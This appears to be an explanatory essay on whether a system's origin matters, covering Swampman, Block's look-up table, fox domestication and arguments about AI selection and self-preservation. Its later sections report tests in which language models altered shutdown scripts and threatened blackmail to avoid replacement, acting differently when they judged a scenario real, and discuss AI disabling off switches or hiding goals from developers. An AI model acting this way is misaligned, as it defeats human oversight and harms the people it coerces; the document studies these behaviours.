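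Tononi later developed integrated information theory, under which this last difference could be real. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and not on what the system does, so a conventional computer that perfectly simulated a human brain would have almost no consciousness. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published experiments with 256 people that tested this theory against a rival, and important predictions of both failed. Even if Tononi is right, consciousness would depend on a system's present structure and not on whether selection produced it, so an engineer who copied that structure exactly would also copy the consciousness.

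Language models make Corbin's test harder to use. They learn from what people have written about their feelings, so they can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any. Finney's version of functionalism avoids this problem because it requires the same internal organisation, but it leaves open whether a system that behaves like a person and works differently has feelings.

No experiment has shown that selection makes a system conscious. If selection did, the difference between selectional and instructed systems would matter in practice even when they performed equally well, because people would have a reason not to hurt the selectional system that would not apply to the instructed one. Step 2 of the equal-performance argument would then be false.

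## Same behaviour, different history or workings: Swampman and the look-up table

No two real systems match perfectly, so philosophers who want to isolate the effect of origin have to imagine a pair that does. The best-known example is Swampman, who is physically identical to a real man but has no past. Another thought experiment isolates the effect of internal workings by imagining a machine that converses as sensibly as a person but only looks up its replies in a table.

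### A man without a past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact replica of him. The replica goes home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference. But Davidson held that it could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them. He also did not see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

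Ruth Millikan had described a similar duplicate three years earlier. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) explains that Davidson was concerned that his replica had not learned anything from the world, whereas she was mainly concerned that her duplicate had no evolutionary ancestors. Swampman could presumably learn from the world by living among people for a while, but he could never acquire evolutionary ancestors.

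### Functions that depend on history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Millikan and Karen Neander explain this by past selection. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise didn't help those ancestors survive. The theory also explains how an organ can malfunction. A heart that has stopped pumping still has the function of pumping, because its function depends on what earlier hearts did.

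Teleosemantics applies the same idea to thoughts. When a small dark object moves past a frog, a signal in its brain makes the frog snap at it. Earlier frogs benefited from this signal because the moving object was usually food, so the signal means roughly that food is there. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the signal is false. Without this history, nothing would determine what the signal was supposed to indicate, so it could not be wrong.

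Swampman's heart therefore pumps without having the function of pumping, and his brain has no function either. Millikan concludes that he does not think at all, because an activity with no purpose is not thinking.

Millikan argued that this is more than a dispute about words, though she recognised that it might be one, like the dispute about William James's squirrel. Her reason was that people and Swampman do not belong to the same "real kind", a group whose members resemble one another for a reason that lets us learn about the rest from a few. Humans form such a group because their genes are copied from a common stock. Davidson and Swampman form another because their bodies have the same structure. If humans in general salivate at the smell of food, Davidson probably does, so Swampman probably does too. But the inference to Swampman depends on his being a copy of Davidson, because he has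 no other connection to humans in general.

Millikan also argued that only history can determine whom a thought is about. Suppose Swampman sees the sister of Davidson's wife in the garden and takes her for the wife. One could say this is a mistake because his thought is about whoever would usually cause it. But the wife could wear a disguise, and a stranger in Australia who looks just like her could move in next door. Millikan found no principled way to decide which of these possible encounters should count without appealing to the thinker's past.

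This is a serious difficulty for theories that rely only on what Swampman would do, but it doesn't show that he has no thoughts. It might show only that his thoughts have less definite referents than Davidson's did.

### Three replies

Many philosophers think Swampman refutes teleosemantics, because it seems obvious to them that he has thoughts. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this as their main reason for rejecting the theory, even though they shared its aim of explaining thought in natural terms.

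David Papineau replied that teleosemantics is an empirical theory, like the theory that water is H₂O. Chemists have no reason to change their minds just because we can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. Similarly, an imaginary man without a history is not evidence about what beliefs are in real people. This reply defends teleosemantics against the objection but gives no positive reason to accept the theory.

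Others think the Swampman case is too remote to teach us anything. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in human blood, has two kinds of chain. One of them is a sequence of 141 amino acids, each of which could be any of 20 kinds. If amino acids joined at random, the chance of getting that exact chain would be about 1 in 10¹⁸³. Millikan also reports a chemical objection from biologists, who say that such large molecules cannot form just by throwing the right parts together, because they won't stick. Cells build them through long series of reactions, each with its own catalysts.

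Millikan then considers whether physics might allow Swampman after all, since its basic laws also allow processes to run in reverse. A body can decompose in a swamp, so in principle a swamp could recompose one. But the resulting man would be running backwards, with his cells growing younger and his food returning to his plate, so he could hardly go home and greet his friends. She offers this argument partly as comic relief. Even if it shows that Swampman is impossible, it doesn't settle what a theory of thought implies about him.

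Daniel Dennett rejected the search for a deep fact about such cases. In *Get Real* (Dennett, 1994), he asked whether a cow's offspring would be a shark if it were atom-for-atom identical to one. He doubted that sharks have an essence that could settle the matter. He was then working with engineers at MIT on Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn as an infant does, and he thought philosophers should be able to explain their distinctions in terms that would help such a project. The engineers would not care if Cog lacked "intrinsic intentionality", thoughts that are about things in their own right, unless this caused it to make mistakes or fail to learn.

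This is close to the argument that two systems that perform equally differ only in what they are. It also does not really conflict with Millikan's theory on that point, because she holds that there is a fact about whether Swampman thinks but does not claim that he would behave differently if he did.

### What a doctor would do

Suppose Swampman gets pneumonia. A doctor who has never heard of the lightning gives him the antibiotic that would have cured Davidson, and it works. On Millikan's theory, his lungs are not malfunctioning, because there is nothing they are supposed to do. But the doctor only needs to know that he is short of breath and will die without treatment.

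If she learns what happened, she should still ask for Davidson's medical records. If Davidson was allergic to penicillin, Swampman is too, although he has never taken any. If Davidson had measles as a boy, Swampman has immune cells that recognise the virus. Heart disease in Davidson's family suggests that Swampman is at risk too, because he has the same genes.

History would matter a lot to a doctor who knew only that lightning had produced something that looked like a man. She would have no reason to expect a heart in its chest or blood in its veins. She expects these in an ordinary patient because he had human parents. Davidson's story removes the need for this historical evidence by stipulating that the copy is exact.

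If Swampman has no beliefs, his signature on a consent form does not express a decision, and he has no wishes for the doctor to respect. However, *Teleosemantics and Swampman* allows that he might still have conscious feelings on this theory, so she would still have to give him an anaesthetic. A theory that made selection necessary for consciousness would imply that he felt nothing, which would make more difference to how people ought to treat him. But anyone unsure of such a theory would have good reason to be careful.

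Davidson's widow and his bank could also treat Swampman differently from Davidson, because Swampman never married her or signed the mortgage, however clearly he seems to remember doing both. Marriages and debts bind particular people, so they are an exception to the claim that what we should do about something depends only on how it performs. But this exception doesn't depend on whether chance, selection or design produced him, since a copy that scientists had built deliberately would not be Davidson either.

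### Can design give something a function?

Fred Dretske imagined a whirlwind assembling an exact double of his car, a Toyota Tercel. If the fuel gauge needle stuck in both cars, the original's gauge would be broken. On a historical theory, the double's gauge would not be, because nobody had put its needle there to show how much fuel was left.

A history of design can therefore give something a function, as a history of selection can. The main difference is when the function begins. An inventor's first tin-opener is for opening tins even if it never opens one, because she made it for that purpose. On Millikan's theory, a new mutation that slightly improves a heart valve has no function of its own until it has spread or persisted because of the improvement.

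Some devices get functions from both their designers' intentions and selection. The ST5 antenna has the function of communicating with the ground because engineers wanted it to do that, even though a program found its shape. In Adrian Thompson's tone circuit, some cells with no connection to the output still helped the circuit work. Thompson did not intend them to do anything, but if selection kept them because they improved the circuit's score, they have a function for the same reason that a heart does.

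Swampman is a poor test of the difference between evolved and designed things, because evolved and designed things both have histories that can give their parts functions. If an engineer built a copy of Davidson, its heart would have the function of pumping from the start, while Swampman's heart would not. A doctor would still treat both hearts the same way.

### A machine that looks up its replies

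Swampman has the same internal workings as Davidson, so the Swampman case cannot show whether workings matter when behaviour is the same. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block devised a case that can. He was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Block first improved the definition by leaving out the judge's opinion, because judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If somebody mentioned her father, it produced a question about what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block instead defined intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any series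 of remarks, including remarks that nobody actually makes. He then described a machine that meets this definition.

1. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. They might use the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.
2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
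3. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.

Block's look-up table machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it in the table. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

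An older objection to defining mental states by behaviour was that a good enough actor could hide a pain or pretend to have one, so pain cannot be just a tendency to wince and groan. This did not show the same for intelligence, because it was hard to see how something unintelligent could imitate intelligence perfectly, until Block described a machine that does.

Block thinks a system can be intelligent without working as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, although their brains process information differently, and he thinks it would be prejudice to call them unintelligent. He objects only to certain ways of processing information, such as very simple retrieval from an enormous memory. His argument also does not depend on the machine's history. He would consider it just as unintelligent if it had arisen by cosmic accident, without programmers.

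The look-up table already holds every reply it will ever give, as Peter Medawar's jukebox holds every record it will play. It fits David Ellerman's account of selection in one respect, because all the possible conversations exist beforehand and each remark eliminates most of them. The number of alternatives also grows exponentially, a disadvantage that Ellerman saw in such mechanisms.

### The size of the table

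In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that written English carries about one bit of information per character. A reader who has seen the text so far can guess the next character so well that, on average, learning it tells her about as much as learning the result of a coin toss. There are therefore about 2ⁿ likely texts of n characters. For 1,000 characters, which is roughly 200 words or a minute of talk, this gives

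2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ conversations.

The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 10²²¹ conversations. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, as in Block's second version of the machine. If the judge types half the characters, the table then has to cover only the judge's 500 characters, but that still allows 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, different series of remarks.

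In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) calculates how long such a machine could last. He supposes that it could store one bit in every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across, roughly the smallest scale at which physics allows storage. The universe could then hold about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Since 10²⁰⁰ is about 2⁶⁷⁰, a table that filled the universe would run out after roughly 670 characters, in less than a minute of conversation. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more, the table would last less than five minutes.

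Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined these figures.

| Machine | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe | 36.6 seconds |
| As large as a universe ten times as old | 37.2 seconds |
| Small enough for signals to cross it in time to reply | about 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

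The times change so little because every extra character doubles the size of the table. Block suggested limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. If this cut the information in each word from five bits to one, a table that filled the universe could cover a conversation about five times as long, or a little over three minutes.

Present computers could not store a table for even 5.6 seconds of conversation. A table of 10²⁴ bits, probably more than all the data storage in the world, would cover only about 80 characters, or 4.8 seconds. In five-minute tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. A table of every possible five-minute conversation would be far too large to store, so GPT-4.5 must have produced its replies another way.

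### What a conversation can prove

A judge can ask only a few questions, so a machine might pass because its look-up table happens to cover them. Shieber answers this objection with statistics. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible lines of questioning. If the judge chooses 100 of them at random, the chance that the machine handles at least three-quarters of those is less than 1 in 500. If she chooses 1,000, the chance is less than 1 in 10²⁷. A judge can therefore become almost certain that a machine that passes can also handle most of the questions she did not ask, and no table is large enough to do that.

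This works only if the machine's makers can't predict the questions. A company could prepare its machine for certain questions and then publish an impressive transcript, and readers couldn't tell. Shieber compares this to a rigged demonstration and concludes that people who want to be sure have to question the machine themselves.

Shieber grants Block's logical point that sensible replies alone cannot be what intelligence is, because a definition has to hold in every conceivable case and a table larger than the universe is conceivable. Block had anticipated the objection that the table would be too large, and replied that his machine needed only to be logically possible. He added that it might even be physically possible if matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, because a small space could then hold unlimited information. Shieber answers that, under current physics, the surface area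 of a region limits how much information it can hold, even if matter is infinitely divisible.

Some philosophers proposed adding to the definition of intelligence that a system must avoid an exponential explosion. Block replied that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. He is right about the definition, but Shieber's calculation shows that a judge can check the condition from outside, because anything that replies sensibly for long enough must avoid the explosion.

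The calculation does not rule out every unintelligent way of producing sensible replies. Block also suggested that a computer might not be intelligent if it predicted what a person would say by calculating the motion of every particle in his body. Its memory need not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so Shieber's limit does not exclude it. Block made the same suggestion about a robot that works out its replies from a description of a person's psychology, though Shieber reports that Block later thought this second claim went too far. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from the table, and accepts that another argument against the Turing test might succeed.

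### Possible in logic but not in practice

The look-up table is not a practical reason to distrust a system that has conversed sensibly and at length on subjects the judge chose. It would be a counterexample to the equal-performance argument only if it could perform as well as a person, and no physical table can. A table small enough to build might match a person on a prepared test, but it would fail when the questions changed or the conversation went on too long.

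More generally, if two ways of working could give equal results only with impossible resources, wide enough testing will reveal a difference in performance. A look-up table therefore differs in practice from a system that composes its replies, as does a search through a trillion parity rules from a few lines of algebra. Broad tests can thus reveal something about how a system works, though they may leave several possibilities open, as they would with Block's Martians.

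They cannot reveal history in the same way. Swampman needs no more memory than Davidson did, and no amount of conversation or medical examination would expose him. He is extremely unlikely to exist, but simpler things, such as keys and antibodies, can easily have the same structure but different origins.

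## Tame foxes and the goals of selected systems

Two systems with the same abilities can have different goals. One chess program may play to win while another, just as strong, plays to keep a beginner interested. A goal here means an outcome that a system tends to bring about by whatever means are available, whether or not it feels anything. People often expect evolved systems to seek survival and power, because natural selection rewards both, and designed systems to seek only what their designers specified. If they are right, a system's origin helps predict its goals, even among systems with the same abilities.

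### Breeding foxes for tameness

In 1959, at the Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers raise for fur. He wanted to see whether selecting only for tameness would produce other features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. Lyudmila Trut led the work after his death. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the experiment's first forty years.

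Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His group did not train the foxes and gave them little contact with people, so that differences in tameness would mainly reflect their genes. Each month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers sorted them into three classes. The wildest fled or bit, the middle class put up with handling, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation the researchers had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. The elite made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

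The selection was severe. In the later years, the researchers usually let no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. They also estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Animal breeders predict the effect of such selection with a simple equation,

change per generation = h² × S,

where S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average and h² is the share of this excess that they pass on. If tameness follows a normal distribution, the top 4.5% of males are on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females 1.4, so S is about 1.75. With h² at 0.35, each generation would be about 0.6 standard deviations tamer than the last. The real change was probably slower, because selection uses up variation and parents do not pass on every genetic effect. But even at half this rate, the average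 fox after ten generations would be as tame as the tamest one in 740 of the original population.

In 1970 the institute began selecting a second line of foxes for aggression. Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, explain that fur farms usually got rid of very aggressive foxes and that the researchers wanted to preserve this behaviour for study. They chose foxes that became intensely hostile while a person was still far away. To test whether upbringing explained the difference between the lines, researchers swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos. According to the University of Illinois' *History of The Fox Domestication Project*, these experiments showed that the difference was genetic.

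Both lines were bred from farm foxes by selection, but foxes in one line seek people out and foxes in the other threaten them. Knowing that an animal evolved therefore doesn't help much in predicting how it will treat people, unless we also know which animals got to breed.

Selection changed the tame foxes' behaviour towards people much more than their behaviour towards one another. Pups tested in groups snarled fiercely at each other as they competed for the handler's attention. The tame foxes also seem to have become dependent on people. Several escaped from the farm over the years and all came back, and Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild.

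### The founders' earlier history

Belyaev's founding foxes came from farms and were already tamer than wild foxes, according to Trut's article, though popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the founders back to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start a fur-farm industry in Russia. A photograph from 1922 shows him holding one of his foxes in his arms. On this account, friendliness already existed in the foxes, and Belyaev made it much more common.

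Lord and colleagues also doubt that selection for tameness produced the other changes. White patches occurred in 12% of the tame line and 1% of unselected foxes, but Canadian farmers had already bred foxes for such markings. Nobody had shown that the tamer foxes within the line were more likely to have white patches, and a difference this large can arise by chance in such a small population. Wright and colleagues reply in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepting some of the points about the founders but calling the criteria for a domestication trait too strict. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answer in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the data are still insufficient.

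Selection for tameness still matters despite the founders' history. Kukekova (2012) notes that most farm foxes still reacted to people with fear and aggression after more than a century of captive breeding. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide, concludes only that the speed of the change is now harder to measure. The contrast between the tame and aggressive lines still holds, since both came from farm stock.

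### Will competition make AI systems selfish?

Companies copy and develop the AI systems that succeed and abandon others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this is enough for natural selection to occur, and that it will tend to make the most influential systems selfish. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

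1. Variation: the systems differ from one another.
2. Retention: new versions resemble earlier ones. They need not be copies, and it is enough if developers reuse a design or one system imitates another.
3. Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

AI systems meet all three, but Hendrycks still has to show which traits will spread. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps its own information spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to be selfish. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI only not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money, so competitors will be tempted to copy it. Similarly, a system that a company has built into its daily operations is more likely to survive than one it can easily switch off. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could take minutes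 instead of decades, and that less careful developers may outcompete those who build unselfish systems.

Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. If new versions keep the trait unchanged, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z measures the trait, w is the number of successors a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more successors, and negative if they leave fewer. The equation applies to any trait and any cause of success, so it cannot show by itself that selfishness will spread.

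For example, suppose half of AI systems resist removal. If the resistant systems leave 1.2 times as many successors as the others in each round, they will make up 86% of the population after ten rounds. If customers dislike them and the other systems have that advantage instead, the resistant systems' share will fall to 14%. Lewontin's three conditions hold in both cases.

This is close to the main objection in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development can meet the three conditions but consider these only a minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, changes are small, and nobody directs the process. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from many competitors, make large changes at once, and have a purpose in mind when choosing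 what to keep.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems with domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this test, the house cat is only partly domesticated, because most cats choose their own mates. Many dog breeds have become meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or did not let them breed. People likewise decided which GPT models to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself.

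They do not claim that domestication makes a system safe. Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money.

| Population | Who or what selects | For what | Do variants reproduce themselves? |
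|---|---|---|---|
| Wild foxes | Their surroundings, including other foxes | Surviving and raising young | Yes |
| Foxes in Novosibirsk | Researchers | Tameness in one line, aggression in the other | Only when researchers mate them |
| Commercial AI systems | Developers, customers and regulators | Usefulness, price, and safety as far as people can judge it | No, developers build and copy them |
| Feral AI systems | Their surroundings, including other AI systems | Getting and keeping computing power | Yes |

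### How much control does a market give?

The comparison with Belyaev's foxes is weakest when many people select for different things. Belyaev decided which foxes bred, but no one has that power over all AI systems. Hendrycks expects competition to favor performance over safety, and argues that it already has. Early chess programs followed rules that people could inspect, while later systems learned for themselves in ways that even their developers do not fully understand.

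Boudry and Friederich answer with examples of other technologies that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete for passengers who want to travel safely, and an accident can ruin an airline. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer under strict regulation. They also argue that people can select systems successfully without fully understanding them. Breeders did so with plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

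These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. But a plane crash is sudden and public, and investigators can usually find the cause. Customers and regulators would have much more trouble selecting against an AI system whose harm was gradual or fell mainly on people who didn't buy it.

People might also control which systems they install without controlling which ones they can remove. A company may choose several systems for their low price and find years later that it can easily replace all but one. That one stays because it is hard to remove. This is a long way from a system that actively protects itself, but it shows how a trait can spread without anyone wanting it or selecting it on purpose.

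A fox pup cannot know that its chance of breeding depends on how it treats the experimenter's hand, but a capable AI system might recognise a test, work out what its developers want to see and hide everything else. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would hide its goals to protect itself only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They add that for natural selection to be the cause, systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and acting. This is a good reply to the claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, but it is less reassuring about deception, because a system could acquire a reason to hide its goals in another way.

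### Would a designed system stop acting?

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, argues for a more radical difference between evolved and designed systems. A designed AI has an explicit utility function, a formula that scores each outcome, and it chooses actions that raise the score. Evolved systems have only an implicit utility function, the persistence of their kind. Hunger, pain and lust guide individual animals because they helped the animals' ancestors survive and reproduce.

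Menezes illustrates the argument with a sliding puzzle that has eight numbered tiles and one empty space. After n steps, the program's score is

100 − n if the tiles are in order, and −n if they are not.

From the starting position in his example, the program can solve the puzzle in two moves and score 98. If it could also change its own utility function, it could replace the formula with one that always gives infinity. No arrangement of the tiles could then score higher, so the program would have no reason to move another tile.

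Designers might try to prevent such changes, but Menezes argues that a designed superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, could get past any protection. It would then become inert, whereas an evolved superintelligence would not, because evolutionary pressure favours whatever persists. He concludes, paradoxically, that the better people protect a designed system's utility function, the more dangerous the system becomes, because it has more time to start an evolutionary process of its own before it becomes inert.

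The argument depends on which formula the program uses to judge the change. If it uses its present one, rewriting the formula scores −1, because it takes a step and leaves the tiles out of order, while solving the puzzle scores 98. The program would choose the change only if it sought the highest number its scoring system could produce, whatever that number measured. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed formally in 2016 that an agent which foresees the effects of changing itself, and judges them by its present utility function, has no reason to replace that function with an easier one.

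Even a program that did seek the highest number might not become inert. If it scored every outcome as infinity, nothing it did could change its score. But if it gave itself a million points for each second it kept running, it would have a strong reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

The other half of the argument rests on confusing individuals with populations. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Some pressed it thousands of times an hour. Rats evolved, but individual rats could still bypass the rewards that normally guide them to food. Evolution would remove such rats only over generations, and only if they left fewer offspring.

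Developers can have the same effect on designed systems. A company that found its AI doing nothing would switch it off and keep a version that worked. Menezes recognises evolved programs as a mixed case of this kind, because they persist only by solving problems that people set. But the same can be true of programs written by hand, so his contrast is really between systems that face selection and those that do not.

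### Self-preservation as a means

A system can protect itself without having evolved. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that survival is useful for almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich quote his conclusion that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them without it, but they set his argument aside because it does not depend on natural selection.

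Suppose an AI's only goal is to finish a report, and success is worth 1. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, so its expected score is 0.8. If disabling the switch uses time and effort worth 0.05, the expected score rises to 0.95. The AI will therefore disable the switch, even though it places no value on its own survival.

The same reasoning can lead it to accept being switched off. If another system would take over and finish the report 90% of the time, leaving the switch alone gives a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 chance that the report gets finished, which is better than 0.95. An animal with an evolved fear of death would usually stay afraid even if it knew a competent replacement was available. A system that protects itself only as a means to another goal should therefore behave differently from one that values survival for its own sake, but only when the two motives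 conflict.

Omohundro's argument also applies only if the system can plan, recognise that someone could switch it off, and has some way to prevent that. Boudry and Friederich give the example of an ordinary chess program, which is designed to win but has no conception of itself or of how it affects the world. Designers could also make accepting shutdown one of the system's goals, though they would have to make sure that training produced that goal.

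Evolution does not always produce self-preservation either. Honeybee workers sting mammals even though doing so kills them, because their ancestors' colonies did better when workers defended them. Whether a system evolved or was designed therefore does not settle whether it will protect itself.

### Tests on trained models

In tests during 2025 and 2026, researchers found that some language models sometimes acted to avoid being shut down or replaced. The research group Palisade gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some models altered the shutdown program so they could continue, in some cases after being explicitly told not to interfere. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, where a model could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models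 threatened to reveal the affair.

These models came from gradient training, not from competition among self-copying programs, so their behaviour is not evidence that natural selection has made AI systems selfish, and it has several other possible explanations.

- The model may protect itself in order to finish its task, as Omohundro predicted.
- Training may have rewarded it so often for completing tasks that it treats a shutdown as one more obstacle.
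- It may imitate people, or the machines in science fiction, because it learned from text about both. In that case an evolved fear of death has reached a designed system through human writing.
- It may have misunderstood which of two conflicting instructions mattered more.

When researchers at Google DeepMind told models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, those models stopped interfering, which suggests that unclear instructions were part of the cause. But Palisade found that models resisted more when told that they would never run again, which should make little difference to a model whose only goal is to solve the problems in front of it. Some models in Anthropic's tests tried blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goals. That does not fit Omohundro's explanation well, but imitation could account for it.

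Another weakness of the tests is that the models may have detected that the situations were artificial. In Anthropic's tests, one model used blackmail much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. A model's written reasons are also uncertain evidence of what caused its behaviour.

Better evidence would come from training otherwise similar models with and without stories about machines that resist shutdown, or with and without strong rewards for finishing tasks, then giving them all the same test. The results would help developers choose a remedy, since clearer instructions would help if the models are confused, but a model that resists because of what its training rewarded may need different training.

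## What counts as an existence proof of intelligence

An existence proof is an actual instance that shows a kind of thing to be possible. Anything that has happened can happen, at least under the conditions in which it did. When people ask whether anyone could build an intelligent machine, the usual instance is the human brain, and they have used it to support claims of very different strengths:

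1. Matter can be intelligent.
2. Blind variation and selection can produce intelligence.
3. Engineers can produce it.
4. Engineers can produce it within a given time and budget.

The brain establishes the first claim by working, regardless of how it came to exist. It also shows that an intelligent system can run on little material and power, since an adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. Evolution establishes the second claim, but only for a search that lasted some four billion years across a whole planet, and nobody knows on how many other planets such a search failed. The last two claims are about engineers, who made neither the brain nor evolution, so anyone who argues for them from the brain needs a further premise.

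Birds proved that things heavier than air can fly, but not that a machine big enough to carry a man could. As the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out in 1901, a machine twice as large as a bird in every dimension has four times the wing area but eight times the weight. The Wright brothers flew such a machine two years later, using fixed wings, propellers and a petrol engine, none of which a bird has. A large airliner now weighs over 400 tonnes, more than 20,000 times as much as the heaviest flying bird. Existence proofs set a lower limit on what is possible, and engineers may eventually go far beyond it.

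### Four versions of the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight in 1976. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes his argument that intelligent animals should give us great confidence that we can build intelligent machines "in short order", just as "birds, bats and insects clearly demonstrated the possibility" of flight. Moravec was therefore making the fourth claim, with a rather vague time limit.

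In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives one argument from the brain and another from evolution. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves, and that such a simulation would be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", without forethought, so people, who can think ahead, should be able to produce it too, and much faster.

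Chalmers recognises that someone might resist the second argument by saying that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. That objection would not affect the first argument, because a brain that arose by luck is no harder to copy than one that was bound to arise. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within three decades.

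The investor Steve Jurvetson made a narrower claim in *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), calling biological evolution the only "existence proof" that an algorithm can produce something more complex than what came before it. He saw design and evolution as divergent paths and expected that an evolved AI would be about as hard to understand as the brain. Both points now need qualifying, because networks trained by gradient descent are also far more complex than the programs that train them and just as hard to understand.

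In 2001, Jim Fehlinger urged Eliezer Yudkowsky to take the brain seriously as the only known example of intelligence. Yudkowsky later used human evolution to argue about how hard intelligence is to produce, as well as whether it is possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he observed that our brains are only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and that ordinary natural selection produced the difference within a few million years. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to find than the last, evolution should have slowed down or stopped before it reached us. He concluded that no steep barrier lies between an ape's intelligence and a person's.

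Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments from evolution for the feasibility of AI. The first is that evolution's success suggests the problem is not too difficult, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. The second is that engineers could repeat evolution on fast computers. Both arguments assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, but the fact that it evolved on Earth is surprisingly weak evidence for this.

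### What every observer finds

Intelligence might evolve on one in ten planets with life, or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, anyone who wonders about the odds lives on a planet where it did evolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that observers would see identical evidence in both cases. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

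People could have evolved on a planet where no animal flew, so they can take the separate evolution of flight in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats as ordinary evidence that flight is not very hard to evolve. Birds were a better precedent for aeroplanes than human beings are for AI, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was.

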